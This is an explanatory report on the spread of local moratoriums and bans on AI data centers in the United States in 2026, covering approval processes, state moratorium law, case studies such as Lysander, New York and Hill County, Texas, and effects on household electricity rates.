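# US local bans on AI data centers: how they passed 500 in summer 2026, and whether consent and capital now limit construction

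## What was reported in August 2026, and the terms needed to read it

An AI data center is a building, or a cluster of buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. The largest ones in the United States use as much electricity as a city. By the summer of 2026, hundreds of American towns and counties had banned new ones, usually for some months. In August 2026, two articles on the technology news site The Next Web linked this resistance to a separate difficulty, paying for the buildings. They concluded that computer chips were no longer the main limit on AI infrastructure.

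The first article, The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback* (2026), appeared on 10 August. The second, *Nvidia stopped funding the AI boom alone, Saudi banks cannot fund theirs* (2026), appeared a day later. It reported that local bans on data centers had passed 500 in July and that Saudi Arabia had announced more data centers than its banks could finance. It also reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had turned to six outside investment firms to help finance its customers, after months of supporting them from its own balance sheet. The article concluded that chips "stopped being the bottleneck some time ago" and that capital and consent are now the limits.

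All three items came from other outlets. The ban count comes from The Information, a subscription news site that tracks bans using legal documents and local news reports. The Saudi estimate, of up to $32 billion in debt for half the announced projects, comes from a report by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, *Financing Saudi Arabia's Data Center Build-Out* (2026). The Next Web took the estimate from Semafor's *Saudi data center capacity projected to boom, but financing a challenge* (2026) and strengthened the wording. Semafor wrote that the banks were unlikely to be willing to assemble that much themselves, while The Next Web's headline says they "cannot". The Next Web also cites the consultants to show that capital is the constraint, but they write on their closing page that "Capital is not the constraint".

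The Financial Times first reported the Nvidia story. In *Nvidia partners with lenders to finance AI infrastructure* (2026), Semafor interpreted it as a sign that Nvidia has a limit. According to Nvidia's announcement (2026), the companies had signed memorandums of understanding by then, with final agreements still to come.

The figure of 500 is a running total, though it is easy to misread in the articles. The Information found that towns and counties passed more than 150 bans in July, which brought the number in force to more than 500 at the start of August, up from more than 300 in late June. Semafor shortened this to a jump from 300 in late June to "over 500 in July", and The Next Web repeated the shortened version.

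The 11 August article also describes New York State as "banning construction outright", a phrase that follows Semafor's *US tech leaders stage data center charm offensive* (2026) almost word for word. A day earlier, The Next Web had described the same order as a one-year freeze on environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, which is much more accurate. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the order pauses certain state permits until the state finishes a study, and that the one-year length is the governor's estimate, because the text sets no deadline.

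The two articles also disagree about chips. The 10 August article lists chips among the things in short supply, along with materials, transformers and labor, and puts its cautions under a heading that calls bans "not even the biggest hurdle". The 11 August article gives no evidence that chips have become plentiful, and it quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on helping customers get "scarce compute". Nvidia also reports that the hourly price of renting one of its older H100 chips on a one-year contract rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026. That looks like a shortage, but it's hard to tell whether chips or buildings are scarce, because a rented chip sits in a finished building with power and a lack of either would raise the price.

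A write-up of an industry panel at The Information had also named capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck. But *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), published on 12 August by the research institute Epoch AI, judged financing "unlikely to be the binding constraint" in the near term. It examined nearly $50 billion of loans behind the data centers and chips of one AI company, Anthropic.

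### What an AI data center is, and how big

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as a building, or a group of nearby buildings with a shared owner or operator, that runs hardware specialized for AI. The computers stand in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a modern AI rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center and enough to power 100 American homes.

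This is why the industry usually measures data centers by power rather than floor space. A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts, enough to supply roughly 1,000 homes by Epoch's comparison, so New York's 50 MW threshold corresponds to about 50,000 homes. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the average electricity use of Seattle. The largest AI data center operating in November 2026 was a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computers alone had about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling and other equipment typically add another 20% to 40% at peak. These are outside estimates, based largely on satellite images and permits, and Epoch expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

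A site near this size costs tens of billions of dollars, most of it for the computers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the capital cost of the 946 MW Colossus 2 data center in Memphis at $35.8 billion. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres and needed a few thousand construction workers.

An AI data center's distance from its users hardly matters, because a signal crosses the 2,500 kilometers from Texas to New York in about an eightieth of a second, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. So a developer turned away by one county can look in another county or state. Electricity narrows the search, since few places can deliver a gigawatt to a single site.

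### From land purchase to operation

In August 2026 the Utah Legislature published a handout titled "No single agency approves a data center". The same is true nationally. No federal statute provides a permit specifically for data centers, according to Ungovr's *United States*, an online legal reference, and most private projects on private land never undergo federal environmental review. Developers get their approvals from local, state and utility officials, and many of these reviews run at the same time.

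**Land.** The developer buys or leases a site, or gets the owner's authorization to apply for permits on it. The deal is private, so residents may not hear of it until the next step.

**Zoning** rules, written by cities and counties, set what kinds of building are allowed where. Local bans apply at this stage of approval. If the existing rules allow a data center on the site, approval is often "by right", meaning that a project that meets the written criteria is approved automatically and officials cannot attach conditions (AI Now Institute, *Establish Conditional Use Permits*). If the rules require a conditional use permit, officials judge each project separately and can set conditions. If the rules don't allow data centers at all, the developer needs a rezoning, which is a policy change that the local government has to decide (Utah Legislature, *Overview of state and local approvals in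 Utah*, 2026).

Rezoning can also be the slowest step. Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), a chart distributed by the Maryland Tech Council, an industry group, allows 12 to 24 months for a rezoning in Maryland and another 12 to 18 for the preliminary plan. The detailed site and engineering plans take 6 to 9 months each, and the grading and building permits take a few months more. Done one after another, these stages take between three and five and a half years, though a project that needs no rezoning skips the longest one.

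State agencies decide most **environmental permits**. Nearly every data center has backup diesel generators, and a large set of them needs an air permit. Construction on an acre or more needs a stormwater permit, and a project that draws its own water may need water rights. In Utah, a draft air permit is open to public comment for at least 30 days, and some projects must first monitor the air at the site, which can add about a year. New York's order applies to environmental permits, and MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* notes that it does not affect local permits ("hyperscale" means very large, usually built for or by a company such as Amazon or Microsoft).

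**Interconnection** is the approval and equipment needed to connect a site to the electric grid. The local utility studies whether its lines and power plants can carry the load, and for large loads a regional grid operator or state utility commission may also be involved in the decision. The wait can be long if the grid needs new lines. Quartz (2026) gives 18 to 36 months for siting, building and starting up a very large data center, but five to ten years for the transmission lines to supply it. Some developers avoid the wait by installing their own gas turbines. The company behind Colossus 2 put its turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch suggests this may have been because approval was faster there.

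Banks, investment funds and the developer's shareholders decide whether a project gets **financing**. The biggest technology companies can pay for much of a site themselves. Others commonly use project finance, which is lending secured on one project's future income rather than on its owner's whole business. In the five Anthropic projects that Epoch AI describes, a developer brings the site, the access to power and the permits. A company set up for that one project then borrows the construction money and repays it from the tenant's rent. This order matters for The Next Web's argument because lenders of this kind want to see permission and power before they commit, so a town that refuses a project can also prevent it from getting a loan.

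**Construction.** The local building department issues the last permits, inspects the work and certifies the building for use. The largest sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to Epoch figures reported in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

### Moratoriums, permanent bans and restrictions

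The press uses "local ban" for two kinds of rule. A moratorium is a temporary halt, usually for months, on accepting or approving a kind of construction. The city council of Charlotte, North Carolina, voted in June 2026 for a 150-day moratorium that leaves existing projects alone, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). A permanent ban forbids data centers in a jurisdiction with no end date. A headline saying that 500 towns "have banned the buildings" gives the impression of permanent bans, but those were rare, at least early on. An older and much smaller tally in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* had 50 active bans and only four more that were permanent.

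A restriction is a rule that a project can still satisfy, such as a noise limit or a minimum distance from homes. The Information counts temporary and permanent bans. The 10 August article described the same 500 places more loosely, as "banning or restricting" data centers, and warned that many local measures are rules developers "can design around". But a restriction can have the effect of a ban. *Site selection considerations for hyperscale data centers*, a guide by the law firm Reed Smith, says limits on building height and placement may rule out a data center even where the zoning allows one.

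### Announced, permitted and under construction

The pipeline is all the capacity that developers have announced or planned, and much of it may never exist. Announcing a data center costs little, and requesting a grid connection costs little compared with building one. New York's queue of such requests stood at nearly 12 GW in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). That is more than eleven times the capacity of the largest AI site on Epoch's list that was operating then or has operated since. Saudi Arabia has about 410 MW running, while one state-owned company there aims for more than 6 GW.

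Permitted capacity is further along, but the term is ambiguous because a project can have zoning approval and still lack an air permit or a grid connection. Capacity under construction is the easiest kind to check from outside because the work is visible in satellite images. Epoch lists a planned data center only once building has started and the project has a good chance of completion. Even then, the final size is only a plan. New Carlisle's planned capacity is 1,925 MW, nearly double what it had in November. The developer of the Goodnight data center in Texas cut its plan from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

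The gap between these categories is wide. The Next Web cited a JPMorgan estimate that builders had not broken ground on 60% of the capacity planned for 2027, and a Goldman Sachs estimate that only about half of the AI capacity due by 2028 would arrive on time. A ban that stops an announced project with no power or tenant removes much less future capacity than one that stops a funded project of the same proposed size in megawatts.

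### What it means for a constraint to bind

A data center needs land, permission, power, chips and money together, and having plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. The binding constraint is the one that, if eased, would allow more construction. According to a Stanford course page, computing capacity likewise grows only as fast as its weakest link, which the page identifies as energy, neither of The Next Web's two candidates.

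Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies have chips for 10 GW of data centers, towns willing to host 8 GW and grid connections for 6 GW. They can open only 6 GW. Another gigawatt of grid connections would raise that to 7 GW, while ten more counties lifting their moratoriums would leave it unchanged. Permission is also scarce, and developers will complain about it with good reason, but it doesn't bind because grid connections run out first.

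In practice, different limits can bind in different places, and a limit that stops one project may leave the national total unchanged if the developer builds in the next county on the same schedule. A six-month moratorium delays a project by six months if everything else is ready, but perhaps not at all if the project would have spent those months waiting for a transformer.

Even a high number of bans does not by itself prove that consent limits construction in this sense, nor does a large loan request prove that capital does. If The Next Web's claim is right, some projects that had power, chips and money should have stopped because a town refused them, and others that had their approvals should have stopped because nobody would lend. There should also be enough of these projects, without replacements elsewhere, to lower total construction. The rest of this report tests the claim against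 these conditions.

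## How a town pauses construction, 2018 to spring 2026

A local ban can stop a project only if the town had the power to pass it, followed the right procedure and acted early enough. The rules on each differ by state. *Moratorium Nation* (2026) is a working paper by Michael Bommarito, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's center for legal informatics. It surveys the law in all 50 states and counts 222 local pauses on data centers and energy projects as of April 2026, covering the years in which such pauses went from rare to common.

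### Where a town gets the power

American states have a general power to regulate for public health, safety and welfare, which lawyers call the police power. States pass part of it on to cities, towns and counties, mainly through laws that let them zone land. The US Supreme Court approved zoning in 1926, in a case from Euclid, Ohio. Judges have deferred to local officials ever since, upholding a zoning rule if reasonable people could disagree about whether it serves the public.

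A town's legal authority depends on its state. About 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, under which a local government has only the powers the state has granted it. Under home rule, a local government may act unless the state has forbidden it. Many states mix the two. In Michigan, for example, cities have home rule but townships depend on the state's zoning statute, so a city and a neighboring township need different legal grounds for the same pause.

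At least 13 states have statutes that expressly authorize local moratoriums, by Bommarito's count, and five more have some provision on the subject. Their time limits vary widely:

| State | First term | Longest total | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 45 days | 2 years | Four-fifths vote; finding of an immediate threat |
| Maine | 180 days | No cap | Short public facilities or inadequate rules |
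| Washington | 6 months, or 1 year with a study plan | No cap | Public hearing within 60 days |
| Wisconsin | 12 months | 18 months | Link to a comprehensive plan; not open to county boards |
| Minnesota | 12 months | About 30 months | Comprehensive plan adopted or in preparation |
| Vermont | 2 years | Renewable | Public hearing |

Most other states have no such statute, and towns there rely on their general powers and on court decisions. In 1955, a New York court accepted "stop-gap" laws against construction. The Town of Mount Morris, New York, cited the home rule article of the state constitution when it stopped accepting data center applications for 12 months.

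A few states rule out construction pauses. The highest courts of Pennsylvania and Virginia have held that local governments there have no power to impose them. A New Jersey statute forbids nearly all of them, but allows a pause of up to six months if a health professional certifies in writing that there is a danger to health.

Counts of moratoriums miss the restrictions in Loudoun County, Virginia, the biggest data center market in the world. The county says it has no authority to impose a blanket moratorium. Instead, in March 2025 it ended by-right approval in its main industrial districts, so each new data center there needs a special exception from the county board, which can now refuse projects.

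### Three weeks in Lysander, New York

A developer proposed a 300 MW data center on 120 acres in Lysander, a town near Syracuse, according to the Rockefeller Institute, a public policy research center in Albany. The Town of Lysander's *Data Center Moratorium Updates* (2026) record that the town board voted 4–0 on 16 April 2026 to have its attorney draft a moratorium. Eight days later the board sent the draft to the town and county planning boards for advice and scheduled a public hearing.

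The town's planning board met at 5 p.m. on 27 April, recommended the law 5–0 and adjourned nine minutes later. *Planning Board Meeting* (Town of Lysander Planning Board, 2026), the minutes, records the members' reasons. Steve Darcangelo believed owners should normally be free to build what the zoning allows, but thought nobody had considered anything like a data center when the town drew up its industrial zone. Matt Hunt, who had helped revise the town's land use plan three or four years earlier, said data centers hadn't been "on anyone's radar".

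A legal notice of the hearing ran in the Syracuse newspaper the next day and cost $117.38, according to The Post-Standard's *Legal Affidavit* (2026). The county, which treats such referrals as routine, took no position. More than 350 residents came to the hearing on 7 May. The town supervisor told them to speak only about the pause, not the merits of data centers. The board adopted the pause unanimously that evening.

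The law's main clause, quoted by county planning director Waffner (2026), bars any town board from accepting applications for "Data Storage Facilities". The town cites the facilities' noise and their demand for energy, cooling and water, and promises a study of zoning, environmental and economic effects. An applicant can ask the town board for relief. The planning board had suggested that the town might want to define "Data Storage Facilities" more closely.

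The planning board's chairman had said the aim was to do the research before anyone filed a formal application. That was prudent, because a developer who hasn't filed one has little legal claim to be judged under the old rules.

The pause was due to end on 7 November, according to minutes of the Town of Lysander (2026). The town had a committee to study data centers by mid-June, but the committee was still working on the environmental questions on 20 November. Unless the board had extended the pause, developers could apply again before the town finished its study.

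Lysander was already pausing large battery installations in the same way. No member of the public spoke at a June hearing on that pause, according to the minutes (Town of Lysander, 2026).

### Emergency votes and procedural mistakes

Some states let local governments act faster. Washington lets them adopt a pause first and hold the hearing within 60 days. Ohio councils normally read a proposal at three meetings, but a supermajority can declare an emergency and put the proposal into force at once, as Norton and Lordstown did. A pause adopted under California's urgency procedure also takes effect immediately, but the procedure is hard to use because it requires a four-fifths vote and a finding of an immediate threat.

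A town that rushes a moratorium risks losing it in court, because courts strike down moratoriums over procedure more often than over substance. In several states, a council can suspend a zoning ordinance only by passing another ordinance. A South Carolina court threw out a halt on building permits because the council had adopted it by a simple motion. Georgia's highest court took the opposite view in 2001, and local governments there usually act by resolution, which requires fewer formalities.

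Judges also look for findings, the written reasons at the start of a moratorium. North Carolina requires a moratorium to state the problem and the alternatives the government considered, the approvals it will suspend, an end date with a justification, and the work the government will do in the meantime. The Town of York, New York, based its pause on the usual finding that its existing rules might allow data centers without adequately protecting health, safety and the character of the neighborhood. Zoning codes written decades ago often don't mention data centers, which use power like heavy industry but may look like warehouses.

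The promised study also matters legally. In 1976 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a moratorium is valid only if the government acts in good faith, starts the study promptly and adopts the resulting rules without delay. A town that extends its moratorium without having started the study loses its best legal defense.

### What a pause covers and how it ends

The text has to define the buildings it applies to. The Town of Mount Morris defines them broadly, as any site used mainly to run computers, data storage and network hardware as a business. Others set a minimum size so that a company's server room doesn't count. Madison, Wisconsin, exempted data facilities under 10,000 square feet, and Clay County, North Carolina, set its threshold at 2 MW. Bommarito found size thresholds in only 7.5% of the 348 records he analyzed in detail.

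Most pauses apply across the whole jurisdiction, though a county's pause often covers only land outside its cities. Some stop officials from accepting applications, others stop them from granting permits, and DeKalb County, Georgia, did both. Where state law requires a decision on an application within a fixed time, a carefully drafted pause also suspends that deadline. Few pauses do this, though Lordstown's did.

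The most common lengths for a pause are six months and one year. Among the 154 records with a stated length, the median was 365 days and the middle half ranged from 182 to 365 days. Some pauses end automatically once new rules take effect. Mason, Michigan, lifted its 90-day pause after less than five weeks because the city had already adopted a new zoning district for data centers.

Other pauses led to new rules more slowly, if at all. Social Circle, Georgia, began a 90-day pause in September 2025, extended it once and then required a special use permit for data centers from January 2026. Two Georgia counties, Douglas and Troup, appear to have let their pauses lapse with nothing to replace them. DeKalb County began a 100-day pause in July 2025 and extended it twice, to June 2026, while it worked on a five-tier classification of data centers. *San Francisco Extends Data Center Moratorium to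 September 2027* (San Francisco Focal, 2026) reported a ten-month extension in November.

A pause can also become a permanent ban. Monterey Park, California, began with a 45-day urgency measure, and its residents then voted overwhelmingly for a permanent ban. Route Fifty's *Data center moratoriums gain ground in states and cities* (2026) described the vote as apparently the first of its kind in the country.

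### How Bommarito counted 222

Bommarito used AI research agents and systematic searches to collect about 4,400 documents, including ordinances, board minutes, agendas and news articles. A language model sorted 3,925 of them and marked 709 as related to moratoriums. It then extracted about 60 details from each document and assigned a confidence score. Bommarito kept the 348 records that scored at least 0.40 out of 1 and checked them for wrong place names or states and for odd cases. He compiled the list of 222 from the same material and news reports, removing duplicate extensions. A news report is the only evidence for 12 entries.

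About 207 of the 222 entries on the list mention data centers. The list also covers cryptocurrency mining (about 40 entries), batteries (about 16), solar (8) and wind (3), often in the same measure as data centers.

The status of the entries makes a bigger difference. The paper's abstract says 222 communities "have enacted" moratoriums. The project's *Moratorium Nation* (2026) website lists only 148 of them as in force, 24 as pending or proposed, and 50 as expired, replaced or rescinded. Some of the 50 never took effect. The *New York Moratoria* (2026) page on the same site counts a 2025 proposal in Lansing as rescinded, although the town had withdrawn it before adoption. The page also includes Lysander, whose board had only authorized a draft at the time.

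The list also has gaps. It shows no pause in force in New York in April 2026, although the Rockefeller Institute dates a one-year pause in the town of Perth to June 2025. Bommarito warns that small rural townships are probably underrepresented because many don't publish their records online. The better baseline for The Information's later totals of bans in force is 148, though the two counts used different methods.

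Bommarito also reports that 59% of the 348 records don't define the banned use, 77% contain no exemptions and 25% contain no findings. He concludes that local governments often draft these measures badly. Some surely do, but the percentages are probably too high because only 72 of the documents he collected are legal texts of moratoriums. Many of the others are minutes or agendas, which may report a vote without reprinting the law. The share without findings rose from 14% to 25% when he expanded his sample from 98 records to 348, adding more minutes and motions.

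### From crypto mining to AI

The earliest cluster in the data dates from 2018, when a handful of communities in Washington State paused cryptocurrency mining, which, like AI, fills buildings with computers that run day and night. East Wenatchee adopted interim rules that March. Its officials cited the miners' heavy, constant use of electricity, the risk of fire and concern that grid planning couldn't keep up with requests for power. The city extended the rules for a year, held workshops and consulted the local utility. In 2019 it adopted permanent standards for location and noise, and required proof that the grid could supply the site.

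Very little happened for several years after 2018. Of the 213 dated entries, ten are from 2018, one is from 2022, and six each are from 2023 and 2024. About 60 are from 2025, and 130 are from the first four months of 2026.

Large proposals set off many of the new pauses. In February 2025 Marshall County, Indiana, adopted a two-year pause on data centers, solar farms, battery storage and carbon capture. Georgia's run of pauses began in March with a 90-day one in Douglas County, and DeKalb County followed in July after a developer proposed a million-square-foot campus. Troup County acted against a $9.7 billion project that would have drawn nearly 600 MW. The first Michigan townships adopted pauses in November. Ohio's surge came later, with 33 of its 34 dated entries falling between December 2025 and April 2026.

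By then Ohio had 35 entries, Michigan 34, Georgia 24 and North Carolina 19. Michigan's total includes proposals. A news count in early February had found at least 19 in the state.

Towns copied their neighbors. An official in Northville, Michigan, said the city had seen "what was going on in surrounding communities" and wanted to be proactive. Towns also share lawyers and planning consultants, and Bommarito suggests that a developer blocked in one town takes its proposal to the next, where it causes the same alarm. That is plausible, but his data can't show it because they record when each government acted, not where developers went afterwards.

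In one early case, Howell Township, Michigan, adopted a six-month moratorium while a developer was seeking a rezoning for a $1 billion, Meta-backed campus on more than 1,000 acres. The developer later withdrew the request. It's unclear how much the moratorium contributed to the withdrawal, because the township could have refused the rezoning anyway.

### When a town might have to pay

The US Constitution requires governments to pay owners when they take private property for public use, and a rule that restricts land use severely enough can count as a taking. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a rule which permanently removes all economic use of a property normally requires payment. In 2002 the Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* that a temporary halt on development does not automatically require payment.

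The agency had stopped development near Lake Tahoe for a total of about 32 months while it wrote a land use plan. Landowners argued that they had lost all use of their property during that time, so the agency owed them money. The Court disagreed, 6–3. It held that judges must consider a property over its whole life, including the value it keeps after the halt ends, and can't treat the halted months as a separate piece of property that the government took.

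So a moratorium doesn't automatically entitle landowners to payment. Courts weigh the owner's economic loss, reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Owners rarely win under this test. A data center pause should be easier to defend than the Tahoe halt, because the owner can usually still farm the land or build a warehouse on it.

A moratorium's main legal weakness is its length. The Court suggested that halts of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", and some local governments have passed that mark through repeated extensions. Singling out one company is also legally risky. If a county approves one campus and then adopts a moratorium as soon as a second developer applies, the second developer can claim unequal treatment.

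State courts have given little guidance in the states with the most pauses. By April 2026, no Ohio appeals court had ruled directly on whether a moratorium is valid, and no Michigan appeals court had upheld one longer than six months. Many of the one-year pauses in those states are therefore legally untested. They can still delay construction, because a lawsuit may take longer than the pause.

### Projects already under way, and permanent bans

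A vested right legally protects a developer from rules adopted after its project has reached a certain stage, which is a complete application in some states and a permit in others. Georgia's courts may protect a developer who applied for a permit before the moratorium began. North Carolina's statute exempts projects that already have a building permit or an accepted application for a special use permit.

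Towns often exempt pending projects to avoid a dispute. Orangetown, New York, adopted a moratorium in August 2026 that exempted DataBank's planned second data center because the proposal was already before the planning board. The moratorium frustrated residents (Guerra, 2026, *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium*). If a moratorium doesn't mention pending projects, a developer with a vested right can still sue to enforce that right. This is one reason many moratoriums don't stop the projects that prompted them.

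State law can also block permanent bans. Pennsylvania's courts generally require each municipality to leave room somewhere for every lawful use of land. Michigan's zoning law forbids a community from totally prohibiting a land use for which there is a demonstrated need, unless the community has no suitable site. A moratorium avoids most of these problems because it is temporary. In these states, a town that wants to keep data centers out permanently will probably have to allow them in at least one district and regulate them there.

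Landowners can also make a ban harder to pass by filing a protest petition. In November 2026 the town board of Lansing, New York, voted 3–2 for a zoning change that prohibits data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Landowners had filed a petition against the change, and if it is valid, the change needs four votes (*Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban*, 2026).

### Hill County, Texas

Texas cities can zone land, but counties typically can't block development. Hill County's governing body, the commissioners court, still voted 3–2 on 12 May 2026 for a one-year moratorium on new data centers and power plants. It was apparently the first countywide data center moratorium in Texas, according to the local news site Lakelander (2026). The county attorney had warned that the commissioners were exceeding their authority and would probably be sued. Scotty Hawkins, one of the two commissioners who voted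 against the moratorium, also wanted to stop data centers but thought the measure was illegal.

Robert Paterson, a land use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, was less sure. He told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the state has no good test case on the question. He thought Hill County was on "good grounds" because its moratorium had an end date and its leaders wanted to study risks to health and safety.

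Fifteen days later, a developer called RCM Hill filed a federal lawsuit against the county and the three members who had voted yes. The company was planning a 1,235 MW data center called Project Aquila, larger than any AI data center then operating. According to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026), the company said it had spent more than 16 months and nearly $1 million on the project and had contracts to buy over 800 acres for more than $80 million. It had also obtained key planning approvals from the state's grid operator.

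RCM Hill argued that Texas counties have no power to impose a moratorium, and that this one had made the company's rights to buy the land worthless. K&L Gates (2026), a law firm, described the second argument as a takings claim. The company put the county's potential liability at more than $100 million. It also argued that the delay threatened its ability to meet the state's requirements for a grid connection, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in June. A one-year pause can therefore delay a project by more than a year if the project loses its place with the grid operator.

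In early June, about three weeks after adopting the moratorium, the commissioners unanimously repealed it to protect taxpayers from the possible liability. They replaced it with new review requirements that K&L Gates thought might still be onerous for developers. The firm thought the quick repeal appeared to support the view that Texas counties can't halt projects altogether. But a county facing a nine-figure claim has good reason to accept weaker rules even if it might win in court, and the repeal came so soon that Texas still has no test case on the question.

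The takings claim looks weaker than the challenge to the county's authority. *Tahoe-Sierra* allowed a halt almost three times as long, and RCM Hill had contracts to buy the land but no building permit. But if a county has no power to impose a moratorium, even a short, well-reasoned one is void. That question affects much planned construction, because the Tribune found that almost half of the data centers planned in Texas would be outside city limits, compared with 12% of existing ones.

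### Could states override the bans?

Preemption is a higher government's power to override local rules, and Texas used it against a local ban a decade earlier. In November 2014, voters in the city of Denton banned fracking, which extracts oil and gas by breaking rock with high-pressure fluid. In May 2015, the state enacted House Bill 40, which gave the state exclusive control over oil and gas operations. Cities could still set reasonable rules, but only on surface matters such as noise, traffic and the distance of wells from homes. Denton repealed its ban that June.

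Towns get their zoning power from the state, and home rule doesn't stop the legislature from taking some of it back. West Virginia did this in 2025 with a law that bars counties and cities from limiting state-certified data centers. As of April 2026, no other state had taken away local control over data centers in this way.

The politics are less similar. Gas can only be extracted where it lies, so Denton's ban left the owners of gas there with nowhere else to drill, whereas a data center developer can try the next county. Texas also had an agency that had regulated oil and gas wells for decades, but West Virginia removed local control without setting statewide standards for noise or water. By late 2025, some West Virginia legislators were planning to restore local control.

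Solar power is perhaps a closer comparison, because solar developers can also choose among sites and have met local resistance in rural areas. At least 20 states have passed laws since 2022 that limit local control over solar projects, and Illinois forbids local moratoriums on commercial solar and wind farms in agricultural and industrial districts. These laws came after more than a decade of local restrictions on wind and solar. Almost no data center moratoriums existed before 2022, so the small number of state overrides by spring 2026 may only reflect how little time legislatures had to respond.

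## Why residents turned against data centers, 2023 to June 2026

Residents near proposed AI data centers worry about electricity, as East Wenatchee's officials did about cryptocurrency mines in 2018, but on a much larger scale. Data centers used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, after their consumption more than doubled in five years (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, 2026).

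Noise, traffic and lost farmland mostly affect a data center's neighbors, but electric utilities spread their costs over everyone they serve, so a family can pay for a data center far from its home. This may partly explain why opposition is so widespread even though only 8% of Americans know for sure that they live near a data center, as Fortune (2026) reported in June.

### How a utility recovers the cost of new lines and plants

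Most American households buy electricity from a local monopoly, and a state commission sets its prices. Leaving out taxes, the commission works out how much the utility may collect in a year like this:

yearly revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × investment not yet repaid)

Operating costs include fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation repays the utility over time for what it spent on lines and plants. The return pays its lenders and shareholders, so a utility that builds more usually earns more. The commission divides the total among households, businesses and factories, mainly by each group's overall electricity use and its use when demand peaks.

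A large new customer adds costs, but it also adds sales over which the utility can spread its existing costs. Whether other customers gain or lose depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year at a total cost of $1 billion, and that all customers pay the same rate, 10 cents per kWh. A household that uses 10,000 kWh pays $1,000 a year. A new data center would use another 1 billion kWh a year, equivalent to drawing about 114 MW around the clock. The fuel to supply it would cost $40 million a year.

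If the utility has spare power plants, it may only need some new lines, which cost $20 million a year. Its costs then rise by 6% and its sales by 10%, so the rate falls. But the rate rises if the utility has to spend $1 billion on a new plant and lines. Repaying that over 40 years with an 8% return adds $105 million to its costs in the first year ($25 million of depreciation and $80 million of return).

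| Invented case | Added yearly cost | Rate for other customers | Change in a household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility has spare plants | $60 million | 9.64 cents | −$36 |
| Utility builds a plant | $145 million | 10.41 cents | +$41 |
| Utility builds a plant, data center never opens | $105 million | 11.05 cents | +$105 |
| The same, but the developer owes 80% of the plant's cost | $105 million | 10.21 cents | +$21 |

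A new customer lowers other customers' rates if serving it costs less per kWh than the current average, and raises them if it costs more. The data center costs 6 cents per kWh to serve in the first case and 14.5 cents in the second. Households do worst in the third case, where they pay for a plant that nobody needed.

### Special rates for very large customers

The last row of the table shows the main idea behind a large-load tariff, a rate for very large customers. The data center signs a long contract and agrees to pay a minimum bill even if it uses less power than it requested. It may also have to pay for its own lines in advance, post collateral or pay a fee if it leaves early. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware are among the states that have pursued minimum bills or long contracts, according to Watten and colleagues.

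A contract of this kind protects households well against costs that the utility can trace to one customer, but much less against higher wholesale prices. In much of the country, utilities buy power in a regional market, where the most expensive plant needed at a given hour sets the price for everyone. A data center can therefore raise that price for its neighbors even if it pays its own bill in full.

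*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect in Texas if developers build all 371 data centers announced there, which total 38.9 GW by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase, and transmission charges caused 32%.

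The increase depends heavily on the rules the model assumes. It fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed new gas plants near the data centers, and rose to 1.87 cents when data centers didn't share the cost of transmission. These figures are better read as a warning than as a forecast, because developers are unlikely to build every announced project.

### Have data centers raised prices so far?

Watten, Bistline and Blanford estimated that data centers *lowered* household electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. A simple comparison of states wouldn't show this reliably, because developers may pick states where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which electric utilities largely fund.

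The paper therefore uses the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state, as a factor that should affect where data centers go without separately affecting electricity prices. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow the interstates, and data centers tend to follow the cables. After adjusting for population, economic output and region, the paper finds that the extra data centers associated with highways were linked to lower household electricity rates.

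They estimate that doubling a state's data center capacity lowers rates by 3.5%. Their coefficient implies about 2.4%, because they measured capacity on a roughly logarithmic scale, on which a doubling counts as 0.69 rather than 1. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a range of 1.4% to 12.1% on their reading of the coefficient. Without the highway method, their comparisons within states and regions gave effects close to zero.

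Because the 1947 plan never changes, the method can't be used to compare a state before and after data centers arrived. If states with more interstates have cheaper power for some other reason, those lower prices would be wrongly attributed to data centers. But even the near-zero estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that data centers pushed up bills across the country before 2025. Average rates rose 5.2% a year from 2021 to 2024, slightly less than core consumer prices. Virginia, where data centers use more than 20% of the electricity, had increases close to the average, while California's rates rose nearly 40%, largely because of wildfire costs.

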